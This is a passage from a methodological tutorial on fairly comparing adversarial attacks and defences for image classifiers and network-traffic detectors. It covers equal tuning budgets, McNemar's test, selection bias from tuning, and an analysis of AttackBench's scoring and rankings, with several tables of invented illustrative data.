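Carlini and colleagues ask authors to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and to report accuracy without an attack alongside the results under attack. They prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence, over a long table of similar ones. They also want authors to release their code and the exact trained model they tested. When researchers re-evaluated a group of defences from a 2018 conference, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

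For a comparison of defences, the report should also name the tuning model and give every defence's accuracy at every step size tried. It should state how much compute each defence's attacks received, including the adaptive ones. Readers can then calculate the excess accuracy themselves and see whether one defence simply faced a more thorough attack. The main results for the two invented defences might look like this:

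| Accuracy (invented data) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85% | 88% |
| PGD, step size tuned on P | 50% | 52% |
| PGD, own best step size | 50% | 47% |
| AutoAttack | 48% | 45% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 49% | 41% |
| Correct under every attack | 47% | 40% |

The ranking should use the last row, where P leads by seven points. The two PGD rows show that the borrowed step size hid P's lead, and the row for adapted attacks shows a further weakness in Q that the shared attacks missed. If Q's adapted attack had used ten times as much compute as P's, P's attack would need the same amount before the defences could be ranked fairly.

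## Comparing attacks when each has settings to tune

A researcher comparing two attacks needs to put equal effort into tuning each, because extra tuning lowers the model's accuracy under that attack and makes it look like the better method. Unequal effort is safe when an evaluator is only testing one model, because only the lowest accuracy under any attack counts.

Suppose a researcher invents attack N and compares it with an older attack, R, on one model:

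| Accuracy after the attack (invented data) | N | R |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 52% | 51% |
| Settings tuned on the test model | 48% | 47% |

R is stronger by one point in both rows. But if the researcher tunes N and leaves R at its defaults, the comparison is between 48% and 51%, and N appears stronger by three points. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because researchers run a new attack many times on the test models while they develop it, and may run the attacks they compare it with only once, at the end.

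Many papers treat published settings as the fair choice. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), for example, runs rival attacks with the settings from their original papers to ensure a fair evaluation. This protects the rivals from a competitor's careless choice, but the original researchers may have chosen those settings on other models, so they may not suit the models being tested.

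Giving every attack the same value can also put one at a disadvantage. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) compares attacks on commercial image-recognition services. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for how confidently wrong the model must be before the attack counts as a success. The study fixed κ at 0 because the other attacks have no such setting, but acknowledges that real attackers may prefer a larger value. It also notes that its conclusions about the attacks hold only for the chosen settings, and that the researchers lacked the resources to search for the best ones.

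### A protocol for a fair comparison

A researcher can remove most of this bias by treating tuning as part of each attack:

1. **Give every attack the same tuning budget.** The researcher fixes the number of trials and the range of settings in advance, and includes each rival's published settings among the trials.
2. **Count the tuning.** The report states how many passes through the model the search took, as well as how many the final attack took.
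3. **Hold out both images and models.** The researcher chooses settings on one group of models and compares the attacks on another, using new images.
4. **Limit passes instead of steps.** A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Every attack gets the same total per image.
5. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Each attack gets the same number of runs, and the report gives the spread as well as the average.
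6. **Compare the attacks image by image**, with a paired test.

Equal tuning budgets still favour attacks with few settings. Nine trials can cover one step size thoroughly, but trying every combination of just two values for each of four settings would take 16. This advantage is partly fair, since an attack that is hard to tune takes more work to use. Repeating the comparison with a larger tuning budget would show whether the attack with more settings then does as well. An attack with nothing to tune could use its share of the budget for restarts.

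Tuning can take far more computation than the attack. HO-FMN's search over all 12 configurations takes about 9.8 million gradient steps for one model, while a single attack on its 1,000 test images takes 200,000. This matters less if the same settings work on many models, but only a test on held-out models can show whether they do. For instance, the pixel attack tuned on two ResNet-50s had a much smaller relative gain on a transformer.

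Attacks with the same step limit can use different amounts of compute, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*. Some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step, while others add restarts or run internal searches. For example, targeted APGD with nine target labels uses about nine times as many passes as one untargeted run of the same length.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which counts only the images that exactly one attack breaks, also suits a comparison of two different attacks. The following invented results are for attacks X and Y on 1,000 held-out images:

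| Number of images (invented data) | Y breaks the image | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X breaks the image | 480 | 35 |
| X fails | 18 | 467 |

Accuracy is 48.5% under X and 50.2% under Y, a difference of 1.7 points. The whole difference comes from the 53 images that one attack broke and the other did not.

Let b be the number that only X broke and c the number that only Y broke. If the attacks are equally strong, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. It then has an average of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance of b from its average and dividing by the variance gives McNemar's statistic:

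(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 18)² / 53 ≈ 5.45

If two attacks are equally strong, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 5.45 corresponds to a probability of about 0.02, so the data favour X. When b + c is below about 25, the researcher should instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability.

A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of 1,000 images would not detect this difference, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points and a gap of 1.7 points or more would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

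McNemar's test does not correct for tuning. Suppose a researcher tries nine settings of a new attack, all as strong as the rival, and tests each against the rival on the same images. Each setting has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly stronger, and the chance that at least one does can be as high as 20%. The test is valid if the researcher chooses the setting first, then runs the test once on new images.

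The test also applies to only one model at a time. Attacking the same image on five models does not give five independent observations, so pooling the counts would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Cochran's Q test extends the same idea to three or more attacks and tests whether any of them differ. The researcher can then compare pairs, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

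### How much luck helps the best of several settings

Tuning can improve an attack's results in two ways. It can find stronger settings, and it can pick settings that do well on the test images only by chance. The second effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose that nine settings are equally strong and each would leave a model with 50% accuracy over an unlimited supply of images. The researcher measures each on a separate random set of 1,000. The standard error of each measurement is

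√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points

The errors follow a normal distribution closely. The lowest of nine draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average 1.485 standard errors below the mean, a figure that comes from

∫ x · 9 · Φ(x)⁸ · φ(x) dx ≈ 1.485

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. (This integral gives the expected highest draw, which is as far above the mean as the lowest is below it.) The winning setting therefore looks stronger than it is by

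1.485 × 1.58 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

It would show about 47.7% accuracy instead of 50%. A rival attack tested with only one setting gets no such advantage, so it would appear 2.3 points weaker than an attack that is no better.

In practice, researchers run all nine settings on the same images, and the effect is smaller. Every setting breaks the easy images and none breaks the hardest. A sample with many easy images lowers all nine accuracies together, which helps no setting against the others. Only images on which the settings disagree can separate them. If any two settings disagree on a share d of the n images, the winner's expected advantage is about

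1.485 × √( d / (2n) )

Independent results at 50% accuracy disagree half the time, so d = 0.5 and the advantage is again 2.3 points. The table shows the advantage on 1,000 images for other values of d and other numbers of settings.

| Settings tried | Disagree on 50% of images | Disagree on 5% | Disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 9 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
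| 50 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

On real models, an attack's results can vary little between runs. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) introduces a way to spread out the starting points of PGD by first taking a few steps that change the model's outputs. The paper tested ten combinations of step size and number of steps for this first stage on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, running each combination five times with 20 restarts per run. The highest and lowest accuracies in a set of five runs differed by about 0.1 points. The average accuracies of the ten combinations differed by at most 0.05 points.

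Chance alone could produce that second difference. If five runs typically span 0.1 points, the five-run averages of ten equally good combinations should span about 0.06. The results therefore give no reason to prefer any of the ten. The 20 restarts probably reduced the variation, because an attack that fails on an image from one start may succeed from another. Attacks with a single start will usually vary more.

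An advantage of a few tenths of a point from lucky tuning still matters when the claimed improvement is no larger. For example, Variant A+ of the hybrid APGD attack beat Variant A by 0.23 points on one test model. Giving both attacks the same tuning budget makes their advantages from luck similar, and evaluating them on held-out images removes those advantages.

### How AttackBench scores attacks

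The largest comparison of this kind is AttackBench, which covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. These come from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on five models, using the whole test set. On ImageNet, they ran 35 on four models, using 5,000 images. (They give a total of 815 experiments, but these numbers add up to 650.)

Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues enforce this limit without changing an attack's code by putting the model inside a program that counts the passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The program also saves the smallest successful change found, which prevents the "silent success" mistake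 described earlier.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, while others, such as PGD, work within a fixed budget ε. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues run fixed-budget attacks at ten values of ε for each image. For L∞ attacks, they start at 1/255 and double ε after each failure. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, they use the other six runs to halve the gap repeatedly, down to 1/16 of a brightness level. Each run gets about a tenth of the passes, or roughly 100 steps.

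These results give a curve of the model's accuracy at every budget. Write ρₐ(ε) for the accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε. The area under the curve is

area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

A stronger attack has a smaller area. Cinà and colleagues also construct a best attack, a*, by taking the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. The upper limit ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* breaks every image. With ρ as the accuracy without any attack, an attack's local optimality on a model is

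local optimality = ( ρ·ε₀ − area(a) ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − area(a*) )

An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ up to ε₀, so its area is ρ·ε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches a* on every image scores 1.

The area is also the average size of the smallest successful change, with failures counted as ε₀ and images that the model already misclassifies counted as 0. The following invented example has four images, all classified correctly without an attack, with distances in units of 1/255:

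| Image (invented data) | Smallest change by any attack | Smallest change by attack a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none up to 10 |

Here ε₀ is 10. The average is 5.5 for the best attack and 6 for attack a, so the local optimality of a is (10 − 6)/(10 − 5.5), or about 0.89.

The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the fourth image needed a change of 20 instead of 10, and attack a still failed on it, ε₀ would double and the score would rise to about 0.96. Attack a would do no better on the other three images, but its shortfall would be smaller relative to the longer scale. An attack can therefore score high and still fall meaningfully short at the budget an evaluator cares about.

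Comparing attacks over the whole curve keeps any single budget from deciding the ranking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that the ranking of attacks by how well their images fooled other models changed with the budget. An evaluator who needs accuracy at 8/255 should still look at that point on the curve.

The final score, global optimality, is the average of an attack's local optimality over all the models for a dataset. Cinà and colleagues average over models because ranking attacks on a single model increases the risk of overfitting the benchmark.

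### AttackBench's rankings

Targeted APGD came first for L∞ attacks on both datasets, with a global optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The leaders for the other norms were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of pixel values changed) | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |

σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD all search for the smallest successful change. Members of the AttackBench team developed σ-zero and DDN, so an independent repetition would be useful, although every attack faced the same limit.

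The scores for each model show how much the ranking depends on the choice of models. The table gives local optimality, in per cent, for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. BIM is a forerunner of PGD, and k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) is the defence by Xiao and colleagues discussed earlier.

| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Trained for unseen attacks | k-WTA | Trained with extra data augmentation | Average |
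|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| APGD | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| BIM | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 |
| PGD | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| PDPGD | 96.4 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 | 78.3 |

The top two attacks are practically tied. Targeted APGD is ahead on three models and behind on two, and its average lead is less than 0.1 points. Without the k-WTA defence, APGD would average 98.6% and take first place, ahead of targeted APGD at 98.3%, and FAB would rise to third with 97.8%. A researcher who left out k-WTA would therefore recommend FAB as a strong attack and miss its near-total failure against that defence.

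The same thing happens with L2 attacks. The ALMA attack scored 98.4%, the highest of all, on the model trained with extra data augmentation, but only 37.6% on the k-WTA defence. Averaging over five models lowers the rank of such attacks but doesn't show why. FAB's average of 78.3% doesn't reflect its score on any of the five models, so the separate scores should appear beside the average.

The lowest scores need particular caution. On the undefended model, APGD from the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass, computed no gradients and still scored 66.0% for local optimality. An attack that changes nothing should score zero by the definition of that measure. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time instead of 128 together, the same implementation performed about as well as the best implementations.

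### What default settings do to a ranking

AttackBench runs attacks without adjusting their parameters. Cinà and colleagues make exceptions mainly for the number of steps, which they change so that fixed-budget attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack fit within the limit. This policy prevents researchers from tuning their favourite attack and neglecting its rivals. It also suits users who run an attack as downloaded.

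However, the results then measure an attack's defaults along with its method. APGD shows how large that effect can be:

| Test of APGD | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 25.6% | 1 start or 5 |
| L2, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| L∞, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

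In the first row, five starts at each budget used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. More restarts normally strengthen an attack, but when the number of passes is fixed, they leave fewer for the rest of the attack. For the other two rows, Cinà and colleagues point to the different losses as a reason for the gap but don't test whether the losses explain all of it.

Ordinary PGD scored 94.9% in one library and 29.4% in another when used for L2 attacks on the model trained with extra data augmentation. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether step sizes, other defaults or programming errors caused the difference. A user who saw only the lower score could wrongly conclude that PGD is a poor method for that model.

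The published ranking reduces this problem by listing the best implementation of each attack. But this gives attacks with several implementations more chances to do well, much as trying several settings would. σ-zero had only one implementation, its authors' own.

An attack's default settings were also chosen using some model. Because the benchmark's models are public, a researcher could tune a new attack on all of them, save the result as its defaults and then submit it. Averaging over several models only makes this harder, whereas keeping a few models secret until after submission would prevent it.

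Cinà and colleagues observe that none of the first-place attacks in AttackBench uses a fixed step size, and they conclude that shrinking the steps helps. This is plausible, but the winners differ from ordinary PGD in other ways, and nobody tuned PGD's step size for the comparison. An extra ranking, with every attack given the same number of tuning trials on models outside the benchmark, would show how much of the difference comes from the default settings.

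### A common step size or the best one for each attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues make both comparisons in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (September 2026). They attacked programs that sort network traffic into benign and malicious. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input. The researchers measured its strength by the false negative rate, the share of malicious traffic that the detector accepts as benign, so a higher rate means a stronger attack.

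The new attack builds the shared change from many smaller attacks. For each training example that the current change fails to disguise, it runs PGD from several starting points and estimates how far each result lies beyond the detector's decision boundary. It then updates the shared change in the direction that increases the largest of these distances.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set every method's step size for updating its shared change to the whole L2 budget, ε, so that differences in tuning would not affect the comparison. At the smallest budget, 0.04, all the attacks did about equally well. The closest rival, PCC_UAP, caught up with the new attack at a budget of 0.09, where both reached a false negative rate of 0.72, but fell behind again at larger budgets.

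The researchers then tried five step-size rules (ε, ε/5, ε/10, ε/20 and a schedule that shrank from ε/5 to ε/20) on the new attack and two rivals, and selected the best rule for each attack.

| Attack | Step in the main comparison | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | ε | ε and ε/5, about equally good |
| PCC_UAP | ε | ε/10 |
| UAP, an older method | ε | Shrinking schedule |

The new attack came first under both rules, so the choice of step size did not change the winner. The main comparison used the same step size for every method, but that step size favoured the new attack. It was one of the new attack's two best settings, while both rivals did better with shorter steps. Winning under both rules is therefore more convincing than winning the main comparison alone.

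In the second comparison, each attack also had the same number of settings to try. Zhang and colleagues chose the best settings using the same results they then compared, so those results still partly reflect luck in the selection. The effect is probably small because they averaged over 150 runs, but the averages are not evidence that the chosen step sizes would suit another detector.

Zhang and colleagues gave all the methods the same iteration settings but did not count the forward and backward passes each one used, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. With the published settings, one update of the new attack can take about 1,000 gradient computations: ten PGD runs of 50 steps each, then up to 50 more steps from each result to find the decision boundary. If the other methods need fewer passes per update, a comparison with equal passes would allow them more updates or a larger training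 sample, which might narrow the new attack's lead.
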